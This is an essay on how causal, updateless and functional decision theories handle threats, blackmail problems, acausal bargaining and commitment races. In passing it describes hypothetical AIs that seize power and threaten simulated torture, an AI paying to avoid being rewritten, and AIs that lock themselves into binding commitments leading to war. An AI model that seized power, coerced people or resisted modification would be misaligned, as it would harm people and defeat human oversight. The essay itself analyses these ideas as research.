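# Refusing extortion: why some decision theories never yield to threats, and why threats are hard to define

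## Threats, offers and bargaining by prediction

Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain something. An agent that makes a threat plans to make another agent worse off unless it does what the first demands. An offer is a plan to make another agent better off if it does what the offerer asks. Economists and military strategists have studied both since the 1950s, mostly with states, firms and criminals in mind. Since about 2009, a smaller group of writers, many of them worried about artificial intelligence, has asked how ideally rational agents would handle threats when they can predict one another. This work produced several decision theories, or rules for choosing among options. Some of them advise an agent to refuse threats as a matter of policy, even when giving in would leave it better off at the time.

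An agent that follows this advice must be able to tell a threat from an offer, and some plans for surviving a hostile AI depend on how it distinguishes them. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humans ever build a superintelligence that shares their aims, they should use it to simulate worlds in which an AI with other aims has seized power. The simulated AI would get ten real planets if it left people alone, and at best a server to run on if it harmed them. An AI that seized power in the real world could not be sure it was outside such a simulation, so it would have a reason to spare people.

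Matolcsi denies that the pledge is a threat. If the AI also sees it as an offer, it can weigh giving up one planet here against some chance of getting ten elsewhere. If the AI sees the pledge as a threat and has a policy of refusing threats, a worse penalty will not change its decision, and the humans may gain nothing or even provoke it.

### Alice, Bob and the button

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, Tobias Baumann's essay on how to prevent threats that could cause suffering on a very large scale, illustrates how threats work with a much smaller case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

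| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Alice presses the button, both of them end up poorer than if she had never spoken. By the time she has to decide, Bob has already refused, so pressing costs her $500 and gets her nothing. If Bob expects her to weigh that cost when she decides, he has no reason to pay. An offer's weak point comes after it is accepted. If Alice offered to do a job for Bob in return for $1,000, she would have to do the work only if he accepted. *Credible commitments*, a text on deterrence, says that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, whereas a promise does so when it succeeds.

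Daniel Ellsberg's 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) centres on the argument that threats are inherently implausible, because carrying one out is usually against the threatener's interests or irrational. His opening example was a bank robbery in December 1958. An elderly woman passed a New York teller a note saying that the glass on his ledge held acid and that she had two men in the room. The teller could not know whether any of this was true, and he handed over $3,420.

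Bob may have been right to pay Alice even if he thought she was probably bluffing. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* works through the arithmetic behind Ellsberg's lecture. It scores the victim's harm as 0 if he resists and nothing happens, 100 if he resists and is punished, and 20 if he complies. The expected harm of resisting is then 100 times the probability of punishment, so he should comply whenever that probability is above one fifth. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. For Bob it is $1,000 divided by $10,000, or one in ten. Alice only has to convince him that the chance she will press the button is higher than that, so if he reasons this way, he will pay even when he thinks she is 85% likely to back down.

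Alice has a threshold of her own. Suppose she has bound herself to press if Bob refuses. She stands to gain $1,000 or lose $500, so the threat is worth making if Bob is more than one third likely to pay. Ellsberg listed four ways for a threatener to become believable, and each has a version for Alice:

- She can bind herself irrevocably, say by wiring the button to a timer that she cannot stop.
- She can put up a forfeit. If she deposits $600 with a third party and loses it unless she follows through, backing down now costs her more than pressing.
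- She can leave Bob unsure what would be rational for her, for instance by hiding what the button really costs.
- She can appear to be irrational, or actually be so, which was Ellsberg's reading of Hitler.

Targets can make commitments too. In one of Baumann's examples, the target publicly announces that they will never pay, so paying would damage their reputation as well as lose them the money. The United States has such a policy on ransom demands from terrorists. Baumann also gives Bob a second button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and some of his own. If Bob is certain to press it in response, Alice's cost of following through rises from $500 to $2,500. By the same calculation as before, her threat is then worth making only if Bob is more than 71% likely to pay. But pressing the button also costs Bob money, so, like Alice, he has to make his threat believable.

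The table also shows why threats are hard to define. Compared with the row in which Alice presses the button, Bob's payment leaves Alice $1,500 better off and Bob $9,000 better off, as if they had made a trade. Baumann accordingly treats the payoffs of extortion as equivalent to those of bargaining over the gains from a trade. Compared with the row in which Alice never speaks, however, the payment is simply a loss to Bob. Stuart Armstrong likewise complains in *Extortion and trade negotiations* that extortion and trade are hard to tell apart. One practical difference is that paying a threatener encourages others to threaten, while paying a trader encourages others to trade, so the true cost of giving in to Alice may be well above $1,000.

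Blackmail ordinarily means a threat to reveal damaging information, but Ellsberg used the word more loosely. InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013) points out that his real subject was the broader practice of extortion or coercion. Much of the recent work appeared on online forums, where writers kept his loose usage. Armstrong labels a single role "blackmailer/extorter", and several well-known "blackmail" problems in decision theory involve no secret.

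### Choosing an act and choosing a policy

Faced with Alice's demand, Bob can think of his choice as one between two acts, paying and refusing, or he can ask what rule he should have for situations like this. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define a policy as a mapping from observations to actions, which specifies what an agent will do for each thing it might observe. "Pay if threatened" and "refuse if threatened" are both policies, and Bob can have either one even if Alice never threatens him.

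Doing the best thing in each situation as it comes up is usually also the best policy, but the two can differ when someone else acts on a forecast of what the agent would do. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can read the source code of a rich stock-trading AI and has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will then pay $100 million to stop it. Once the virus is out, paying costs the AI less than refusing. Yet anyone designing the AI beforehand would want it to be the sort that refuses, since the researcher would then leave it alone. The main decision theories disagree about which of these two standpoints an agent should take and what the agent should hold fixed while deliberating.

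**Causal decision theory (CDT).** Bob considers what his act will cause. He treats everything his act cannot affect as fixed, including Alice's threat and what she believed about him when she made it. His act can still affect whether she presses the button, so he compares a certain loss of $1,000 with some chance of losing $10,000, and pays if that chance is above one in ten. If Alice is also a CDT agent and has not bound herself to carry out the threat, she won't press the button after a refusal, because doing so would cost her $500 and bring her no benefit. Baumann suggests that targets might ignore threats from agents of this kind.

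**Updateless decision theory (UDT).** Bob holds fixed the beliefs he had before he observed anything, and picks the policy that looks best from there. The theory grew out of a 2009 forum post by Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which asks what an algorithm should output given that other programs may contain copies of it or predict it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a later version of the rule exactly. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

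EU(*f*) = Σ<sub>E</sub> M(*f*, E) · U(E)

where E runs over the ways the world's history might go, U(E) is how much the agent values that history, and M(*f*, E) is how probable the agent considers it on the supposition that *f* is its policy. The agent finds the *f* with the highest total and, on receiving an input, returns whatever that *f* prescribes for it. For Bob the sum includes histories in which Alice expects a refusal and keeps quiet. Hearing the threat tells him which line of his policy applies, and he does not reopen the choice of policy because of it.

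Under **functional decision theory (FDT)**, Bob treats his decision as the output of a procedure, and chooses as if he were setting that output wherever anyone runs or predicts the procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with two calculators that both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but their answers match because they compute the same function. If Alice has an accurate model of Bob, her earlier forecast of his reply to the threat matches his actual reply for the same reason. So when Bob imagines refusing, he also imagines that Alice foresaw it. He holds fixed only what does not depend on his procedure's output, such as the cost of the button.

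Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between FDT and CDT with a game between psychological twins in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin gets nothing. CDT agents defect because neither can influence the other, so each gets $1,000. Each FDT agent reasons that its twin will reach the same conclusion it does, so both cooperate and get $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a weakness in FDT, which is that nobody has a general method for working out which facts in the world depend on a procedure's output. In their preferred version of FDT, agents choose among policies, which makes it similar to UDT. Writers often group the two theories as logical decision theory (LDT).

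Philosophers have not settled any of this. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expected the chooser to take that box alone and leave another $1,000 that is in plain view. LDT agents take only the closed box and usually get the $1,000,000. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) defends taking both boxes in a version where both are transparent, because doing so guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though most people who take both leave with less than those who take one. The dispute is over whether to judge a choice by how well the people disposed to make it tend to fare.

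Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, sides with CDT but thinks that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. The chooser then cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, so CDT itself recommends taking one box. If Alice predicts Bob in the same way, the Bob who is deliberating may be the one in her simulation, and in that case his refusal could still cause her not to threaten the real Bob. A causal reasoner who cared about the real Bob's money would have to take that into account.

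### Bargains between agents that never meet

Prediction was part of bargaining long before people considered agents that could read each other's source code. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) covered both explicit and tacit bargaining. In tacit bargaining, adversaries watch each other, and each knows that the other is interpreting and anticipating its moves. An acausal bargain is an exchange between agents that cannot observe, communicate with or affect each other, so each acts only on a prediction of the other.

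Andrew Critch gives a simple case in *Acausal normalcy*. Civilisation A cares about the welfare of animals, and civilisation B cares about beautiful paperclips. No signal can pass between them, but A could make some paperclips and B could give some animals happy lives. In an ordinary deal, each would learn by talking what the other wanted and what it would do in return. Here, A has to work out by reasoning that something like B probably exists, what it would value, and whether it would help agents that help it. B does the same for A.

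A's paperclips never reach B, so a CDT agent in A's position regards them as wasted metal. An LDT agent sees a link between its choice and B's, because B's choice depends on B's prediction of A. Suppose A loses one unit of value by making the paperclips and gains four if B makes happy animals. A then expects to gain from the bargain if B is more than 25 percentage points more likely to cooperate supposing A cooperates than supposing it does not.

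According to LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, an entry on the forum where much of this theory developed, A can't gain by letting B do its part and then keeping the metal, because a capable enough B would predict the last-minute change of mind and never do its part. Accurate prediction deters cheating, as reputation, retaliation and courts do in ordinary trade. Such a trade is demanding, because each party must be able to predict the other well, think it likely enough that the other exists, and have something worth the other's trouble. Full mutual simulation could also lead to an endless regress, with A simulating B simulating A. Critch replies that the two can reason about each other with arguments or formal proofs, which can refer to one another without running forever. He considers one-to-one trades of this sort less important than norms that many civilisations would arrive at independently.

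Being able to predict the other side does not by itself favour the target of a threat. Baumann considers a threatener and a target who can each simulate the other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target will refuse and so make no threat, but it is just as plausible that the target foresees the threatener's commitment to following through and so gives in. Baumann finds no obvious solution.

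Matolcsi describes his pledge as basically an acausal trade between the possible worlds in which humans succeed in giving AI their own aims and those in which an AI takes over. The people who would hand out the planets never meet the AI that would spare the Earth. There is therefore no moment when one side makes a demand, as there is when Alice makes hers of Bob, so anyone who wants to tell a threat from an offer has to consider what each side would do if it made different predictions about the other.

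## How a policy of refusal protects an agent

A refusal policy can protect Bob only by discouraging Alice from making her demand. If she has already made it and has bound herself to press the button unless he pays, refusing costs him $10,000 and paying costs him $1,000.

Alice estimates how likely Bob is to pay and threatens him only if her estimate is above one third. Suppose she knows him well enough that her estimate depends on what he would actually do if threatened. If his decision procedure outputs "refuse" for that situation, her estimate is low, she makes no threat, and Bob keeps his $10,000. If it outputs "pay", she threatens him and he ends up with $9,000. As long as Alice forecasts correctly, a Bob who would refuse never has to, and nobody presses the button.

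The one-third threshold comes from Alice's payoffs. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann uses the ratio *r* of what a threatener gains if the target gives in to what she loses by carrying out the threat. For Alice, *r* is 1,000/500, or 2, and the lowest probability of payment that makes a threat worthwhile is 1/(1 + *r*). If pressing the button cost her $5,000, *r* would fall to 0.2 and she would have to be more than 83% sure that Bob would pay. If pressing it cost her nothing, she could threaten even a known refuser without losing anything. So the argument works best when the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat.

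### When refusing beats paying

Alice's forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and a refuser whom she threatens by mistake loses everything. Let *e* be the probability that she threatens Bob if he always refuses, and *t* the probability that she threatens him if he always pays. If she always carries out her threats, his average losses are:

- always refusing: *e* × $10,000
- always paying: *t* × $1,000

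Refusing is the better policy only when *e* is less than one tenth of *t*. For other threats, the fraction is the size of the demand divided by the damage the target suffers if it refuses.

If Alice threatens 95% of payers and 5% of refusers, refusing costs Bob $500 on average and paying costs him $950. If she threatens 90% of payers and 10% of refusers, refusing costs $1,000 and paying costs $900, so he should pay. If she is equally accurate about payers and refusers, refusing is better only when she is right more than ten times in eleven. If she can't tell them apart at all, *e* equals *t* and refusing costs Bob ten times as much as paying. A refuser therefore does best against a threatener who can accurately predict that he will refuse.

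Small demands make the condition much stricter. Baumann remarks that Bob might be willing to hand over $10 to protect $10,000, while a demand for $9,000 would be almost as bad as the threat itself. By the same formula, refusing is the better policy only if *e* is below *t*/1,000 for the $10 demand, or below nine tenths of *t* for the $9,000 demand. These figures assume that Alice is the only threatener Bob will ever meet. If paying her would encourage others, paying costs more and the condition is easier to meet. It is also easier to meet if Alice sometimes backs down. For a $1,000 demand, if she presses the button after only half of all refusals, *e* need only be below *t*/5.

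This assumes that Alice looks at Bob's policy before she decides whether to threaten him, and some threateners do not. It also assumes that Bob can recognise her demand as a threat, which requires a definition of a threat.

A less obvious assumption is that Alice's forecast depends on Bob's policy, and not on some trait that people with that policy tend to share. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this also takes both boxes, because the forecast doesn't depend on her decision. If Alice threatened Bob because blue-eyed people usually pay, his *e* and *t* would be equal, and an FDT agent in his place would pay.

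*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* calls that distinction implausible. It argues that if a genetic test and a simulation always gave the same forecast, an agent should not care which one the predictor had used. The objection matters for Bob because real threateners rarely simulate anyone. They judge a target by manner, reputation and what similar people have done, and it is often unclear how much of that depends on the target's own policy.

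### Two standard cases

Soares and Fallenstein's story of the stock-trading AI and the virus is known as counterfactual blackmail. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending $100 million within that time. The researcher is honest, very cautious, and can perfectly predict any agent whose source code he has.

A CDT agent that learns the virus has been released treats the release as settled and pays. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus. An agent that chooses among policies compares a history in which it pays with one in which the virus is never released, so it would refuse even if it saw that the virus was out. Soares and Fallenstein explain that the agent acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was really observing the virus or existed only in the researcher's prediction.

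Yudkowsky and Soares use a variant called mechanical blackmail. The threatener has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. The target then receives a letter explaining all this.

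Yudkowsky and Soares give the letter to Carl, who follows CDT, and to Fiona, who follows FDT. Carl compares paying with refusing and treats the letter as fixed in both cases. He would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, so he pays.

Fiona imagines two outputs of her decision procedure and assumes that the threatener's forecast would change with the output. If the output is "pay", she almost certainly gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", she would almost certainly lose $1,000,000 if she got the letter, but she almost certainly never gets it. She prefers the second situation, so she refuses, and no letter comes because the threatener can foresee her refusal.

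Fiona learns from the letter only which of her procedure's outputs is at issue, much as Bob, under UDT, learns from the threat which part of his policy applies.

She will also refuse a threatener who makes mistakes, as long as the error rate is below 0.1%, the point at which refusing and paying cost the same on average. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the threatener wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. Refusing then costs Fiona $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she refuses, even after she has received the letter and knows that the threatener was wrong about her. They add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They presumably meant 0.11%, which gives $1,100.

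| Case | Demand | Target's loss if the threat is carried out | Refusing is the better policy if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | $1,000 | $10,000 | *e* is below *t*/10 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | *e* is below 2*t*/3 |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | *e* is below *t*/1,000 |

Refusing the researcher with the virus might be the better policy even if he were wrong about refusers more than half the time, because he demands so much. For Fiona, refusing is the better policy only if the threatener is almost never wrong. Both papers start by assuming perfect prediction, which hides this difference.

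### A letter that threatens nothing

XOR blackmail, another problem that often comes up in these discussions, involves no threat. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. (In logic, "XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) The letter explains all of this.

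Refusing does her no harm, because nothing the predictor does affects the termites. But refusing would be bad news, because once she has the letter, it means that the house is infested, while paying means that it is sound. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses whichever act would be the best news, so it pays.

Levinstein and Soares take this as a decisive objection to EDT, and the average losses support them. If *p* is the chance of termites, someone disposed to refuse loses $1,000,000 × *p* on average. Someone disposed to pay loses that plus $1,000 every time the house is sound, since that is when the letter comes. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a trading AI faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter asks for $100 million. An AI that pays would lose about $100.2 million on average, against $0.6 million for one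 that refuses.

Carl and Fiona both refuse to pay for the termite letter, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Carl thinks that he would still have received the letter, the house would still have been infested, and he would have been $1,000 poorer. That would mean the predictor, whom he knows to be accurate, had made a mistake. Fiona thinks that the letter would never have come.

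The disagreement doesn't change what they do in this case, but it does in mechanical blackmail, because paying there really prevents the harm. A CDT agent refuses to pay when it gets the termite letter but gives in to the threatener with the program, so an agent's refusal in XOR blackmail is no evidence that it would refuse a genuine threat.

### The agent with the letter in its hand

Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, thinks that Fiona's advice is insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he imagines someone who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret something that would ruin them. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely reliably, but not infallibly. The target is certain never to be in such a situation again, and refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz says that the target should of course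 pay. He considers it irrelevant that someone who refuses would probably have escaped the threat, because the target can no longer escape it.

The example depends on how reliable the predictor is. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 and the threatener approaches everyone who would pay. Fiona then refuses to pay the dollar only if the threatener wrongly approaches fewer than one refuser in a million. She pays if the threatener is less accurate, as Schwarz would. But Schwarz can stipulate a predictor accurate enough that Fiona refuses, and then they disagree about whether to pay.

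In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Will MacAskill turns the same intuition into a general principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain what situation it is in and what each act will bring, it should choose the act with the highest payoff. The target of mechanical blackmail has this certainty, because it knows that the program is running and that only paying $1,000 will stop it.

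Defenders of refusal reply that a policy should be judged by its overall results, including the times when no letter arrives. Suppose there are 10,000 agents like Fiona and 10,000 like Carl, and the threatener wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. About nine of the Fionas get the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total of about $9 million. All of the Carls get it and pay $1,000 each, for a total of $10 million. Each of the nine Fionas would have saved $999,000 by paying, but the Fionas as a group still lose about $1 million less than the Carls.

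In a reply to a reader, Schwarz agrees that, averaged over a population, selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents, but he doesn't think this is the right test of a decision theory. He would rather compare how well agents choose across a wide range of problems, however they came to face them, and by that standard he thinks CDT usually wins. He also admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

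Yudkowsky and Soares answer the related complaint that their examples simply reward irrational people. They agree that someone could punish agents for using FDT, and that no theory is safe from this. But the threatener in mechanical blackmail doesn't care how her target reasons. She considers only whether the target will pay, so any agent can avoid the letter by being one that would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares call such problems fair, though they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz suspects that any interpretation of "fair" on which FDT always does best has been tailored to FDT.

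Schwarz also objects to how Fiona evaluates refusal. She supposes that a fixed mathematical function has an output other than its actual one, and no one has a good account of what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz suggests that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays in this situation. Such agents could exist, so the supposition is possible, and it would still let her take into account the effect on the threatener.

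Schwarz and his opponents disagree about whether an unlucky refuser who gets a letter is acting rationally. But they agree that reliable predictors will leave known refusers alone, so the case for refusal as protection does not depend on settling what rational choice is.

Schwarz also suggests getting the protection by changing what the agent cares about. A proud or vengeful CDT agent might prefer ruin to submission. If giving in to Alice would hurt Bob's pride at least as much as losing another $9,000, he has no reason to pay her, even when he is sure that she will press the button. If Alice knows this, she has no reason to threaten him. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others.

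### Refusal as precommitment

A CDT agent without such pride can also see the value of refusing if it thinks about the matter early enough. Until the threatener in mechanical blackmail makes her forecast, Carl can still affect it by binding himself to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares note that he would pay for the chance to do so. If he expects her to target him and thinks she is infallible, a binding commitment is worth up to $1,000 to him. With the 0.09% error rate, it is worth $100.

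One can therefore read the case for refusal as a case for precommitment. Schmied proposes this reading in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, hoping to make the advice easier to accept. Everybody agrees that it would be good to have committed to refusing before the threatener made her prediction. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Someone who has done this acts as an FDT agent would, but need not claim that refusing is rational at the time or that present choices alter past predictions. On this view, Schwarz can be right about which act is rational, and people can still have good reason to make themselves act otherwise.

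The two approaches are not quite interchangeable, because a CDT agent usually has to find a way to commit itself and a way to show the threatener that it has. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that an FDT agent facing an accurate predictor gets the same benefit without these steps, since its decision procedure is as visible to the predictor as a public promise would be. Topper compares this to reputation. Ordinarily, what an agent does today affects how others treat it tomorrow, but if they can partly see how it decides, what it plans to do today affects how they treat it today. How much the agent gains depends on how well others can see its decision procedure.

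A bigger difference appears when the threatener's forecast rests on an earlier version of the agent. In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher obtains the trading AI's original source code. The AI then gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent declines. The researcher will base his forecast on the original code, and the agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect how that code behaves. If he forecasts that it will pay, he will release the virus whether or not it rewrites itself, and an agent that could no longer pay would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, depending on its beliefs about the researcher's copy, the agent might even spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

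An LDT agent reasons that the researcher's copy of it faces the same choice and will choose the same way. It therefore rewrites itself, and the researcher, having foreseen this, does not release the virus. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the CDT agent would have declined to rewrite itself even if it had been given the chance before the researcher obtained its code, because the researcher's prediction is based on the agent's original code, and nothing the agent does after its creation can cause that code to behave differently.

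Schmied thinks this problem poses little risk to people, because hardly anyone has been predicting a person's earlier, uncommitted self in enough detail for it to matter. Software is more vulnerable, because anyone who has kept an old copy can run it.

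## When refusal stops paying

A refusal policy can't protect a target from someone who would make the same threat whatever the target's policy was. In a ransomware attack, for example, the attacker spreads a program that encrypts the files on every computer it reaches, then demands money for the key. He often can't tell beforehand who will pay, so a firm that would never pay still has its files encrypted.

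He can still estimate what share of victims pay. Suppose it costs him $1 to attack each computer, he demands $1,000, and withholding the key costs him nothing. He makes a profit if more than one victim in a thousand pays, so stopping him from profiting would require at least 99.9% of victims to refuse. One victim's refusal hardly changes the share who pay, but that victim still loses the files.

A group of agents that reason the same way can do better, if the group is large enough. Suppose Alice can't tell her targets apart, so she has to threaten all of them or none, and she has bound herself to press the button on anyone who refuses. As before, she goes ahead if more than a third of them will pay. Some of the targets are FDT agents running the same decision procedure, and the rest pay. If the FDT agents make up 80% of the targets, their refusal leaves only 20% who pay, and Alice threatens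 nobody. If they make up 40%, she threatens everyone whether or not they refuse, and refusing costs each of them $10,000. So according to FDT, the FDT agents should refuse if they make up more than two thirds of the targets, and otherwise pay.

### Threateners that have already decided

A threatener may be able to read the target's policy and still ignore it, because the threatener has already committed to threatening everyone it meets. Forum writers often compare such an agent to a rock with a demand painted on it.

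*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), opens with an example. In 2050, people with a friendly superintelligence simulate histories in which a different AI seized power and cared only about paperclips. The simulated AI tells whoever is watching that it will one day simulate them and torture them if they aren't making paperclips. Switching off the simulation doesn't help, because similar AIs exist elsewhere. The people read the AI's code, find that it will carry out the threat, and give in. According to the post, their mistake was studying the AI before committing to refuse.

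Whether they should still refuse at that point depends on how the AI came to make its threat. A driver swerves when a boulder rolls into the road, because a policy of driving straight on would not stop boulders from falling. If somebody pushed the boulder because drivers swerve, that policy might have prevented the push, and an LDT agent may drive straight on. Similarly, an AI that adopted its threat because it expected people to give in might not have adopted it if it had expected them to refuse. If the AI would have adopted the threat regardless, a policy of refusing would not have prevented it, as with the falling boulder. The people reading the code may not be able to tell which kind of AI they face.

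### Threats made for an audience

So far, pressing the button has been a pure loss for Alice, but it can benefit her if other targets are watching. Suppose she has twenty targets, Bob refuses, and she presses the button. This costs her $500, but if it makes each of the other nineteen three percentage points more likely to pay, she expects an extra $570 from them. She would then threaten Bob even if she were certain that he would refuse. She might prefer that one target refuse early, so that she could make an example of him.

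Walking away from a deal doesn't build a useful reputation in the same way. People can avoid a trader who is known for wrecking negotiations whenever he doesn't get the larger share, so he ends up with fewer and worse offers. Alice's targets don't have that option. Neither does a small supplier with only one possible buyer, so a refusal to trade can sometimes work much like extortion.

The target may have an audience too, so much depends on how many agents there are on each side.

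| Threateners | Targets | Who gains from a reputation for firmness |
|---|---|---|
| One | Many | The threatener, who can frighten the rest by punishing one refuser |
| Many | One | The target, who can discourage the rest by refusing one threatener |
| One | One | Neither has an outside audience to impress |
| Many | Many | Both sides, and more than one stable pattern is possible |

A government that refuses to bargain with hostage-takers is roughly in the position of one target facing many threateners, which may be why the policy has served some governments fairly well. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had no outside audience of comparable power, so each had to make its threats convincing to the other.

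An audience helps Alice only if it contains people she can frighten. If the other nineteen also have firm refusal policies, ruining Bob gains her nothing and she again loses $500.

### The same argument on both sides

Bob ignores Alice's commitments because she would make them if they could influence him. Alice can use the same argument to ignore his refusals. Each wants to fix a policy and have the other adapt to it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reached the same deadlock by supposing that the two could simulate each other perfectly.

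Game theorists call this kind of contest Chicken, after a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice and Bob's dispute becomes a game of Chicken if each must choose a policy without seeing the other's, and they settle for a payment of $500 when both are willing to give ground.

| | Bob refuses to pay anything | Bob gives ground |
|---|---|---|
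| **Alice insists on $1,000** | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 |
| **Alice gives ground** | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $10,500, Bob $9,500 |

If Alice is going to insist, Bob does best to give in, and if Bob is going to refuse, Alice does best to give in. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which she gets her $1,000 and one in which he keeps all his money. The table doesn't show which one rational players will reach.

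Alice and Bob reason in the same way, but a clash costs Alice $500 and Bob everything he has. She should insist if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to back down, whereas he should refuse only if he is about 95% sure that she will. In a single encounter between strangers, this difference favours the threatener.

### Commitment races

If the advantage goes to whoever fixes a policy first, both sides have a reason to hurry. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this could go wrong among consequentialists, which he defines narrowly as agents that consider only the expected results of their actions, not how they came to face the choice. These agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to anyone who has already made a credible commitment.

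An agent moves first here if it settles its policy before it has learned or worked out what the other will do, regardless of which one acts earlier in time. Merely thinking carefully about an opponent may reveal that the opponent has committed itself, and an agent of this sort will then yield. It therefore has a reason to commit before thinking very hard, which is also when it is most likely to commit to a bad policy.

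In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and punish bullying. One treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later the AIs meet, discover that their rules conflict, and end up locked into all-out war.

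This can happen even if neither AI wanted to exploit anyone. Each adopted something like a refusal policy, but they refused slightly different things.

Kokotajlo thinks AIs could be more exposed to disaster than people are, because an AI might bind itself permanently by altering its own code, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he asks the reader to imagine that she could have made the threat binding. He resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and he is now glad that he had no way to commit himself to it.

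Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, denies that updatelessness would prevent deliberate commitments in these races, even though an updateless agent gets the benefit of early commitments without having to rush into them. He grants that it might prevent careless ones, such as a commitment that an agent makes only because it has never heard of the other side's bargaining rule.

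An updateless agent avoids acting on information that would weaken its bargaining position, the clearest example being the other side's demand. If two updateless agents ignore each other's demands, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each will choose the policy that looks best given its prior (the beliefs it started with), and DiGiovanni points out that their priors may differ.

Suppose Alice initially thinks Bob is 60% likely to give in, while Bob is 96% sure that Alice will. Alice expects $10,400 on average from insisting and $10,300 from giving in, so she insists. Bob expects $9,600 from refusing and $9,480 from giving in, so he refuses. Bob ends up with nothing, even though each of them chose the better option given their beliefs.

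DiGiovanni doesn't think fairness is enough to solve the problem either. Suppose an agent demands only a fair share and rejects others' demands more often the more unfair they are. He argues that this policy reliably prevents conflict only if nearly every capable agent follows it too, or if the agent's opponents choose their policies in response to its own.

He finds neither assumption plausible. Two agents with the same decision theory can still model the situation differently or attend to different evidence, so one agent's choice to be fair may not imply that the other will be. They also may not converge on the most effective way of bargaining, because that depends on the opponent, and they may have learned from different opponents. Nor can the fair agent be very confident that opponents will respond to its policy, since it has avoided making its own policy depend on theirs.

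Yudkowsky proposed a fallback for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each makes a series of concessions that leave both a little worse off, until they meet at a bargain that is still better than fighting. DiGiovanni accepts that this works if both take part, but he describes a misaligned AI, Clippy, that might decline. Clippy expects Friendly, an AI with human values, to back down, and fears that Friendly will demand more once the worst kind of conflict is ruled out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had declined.

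DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one. He objects to arguments that treat this outcome as more or less guaranteed.

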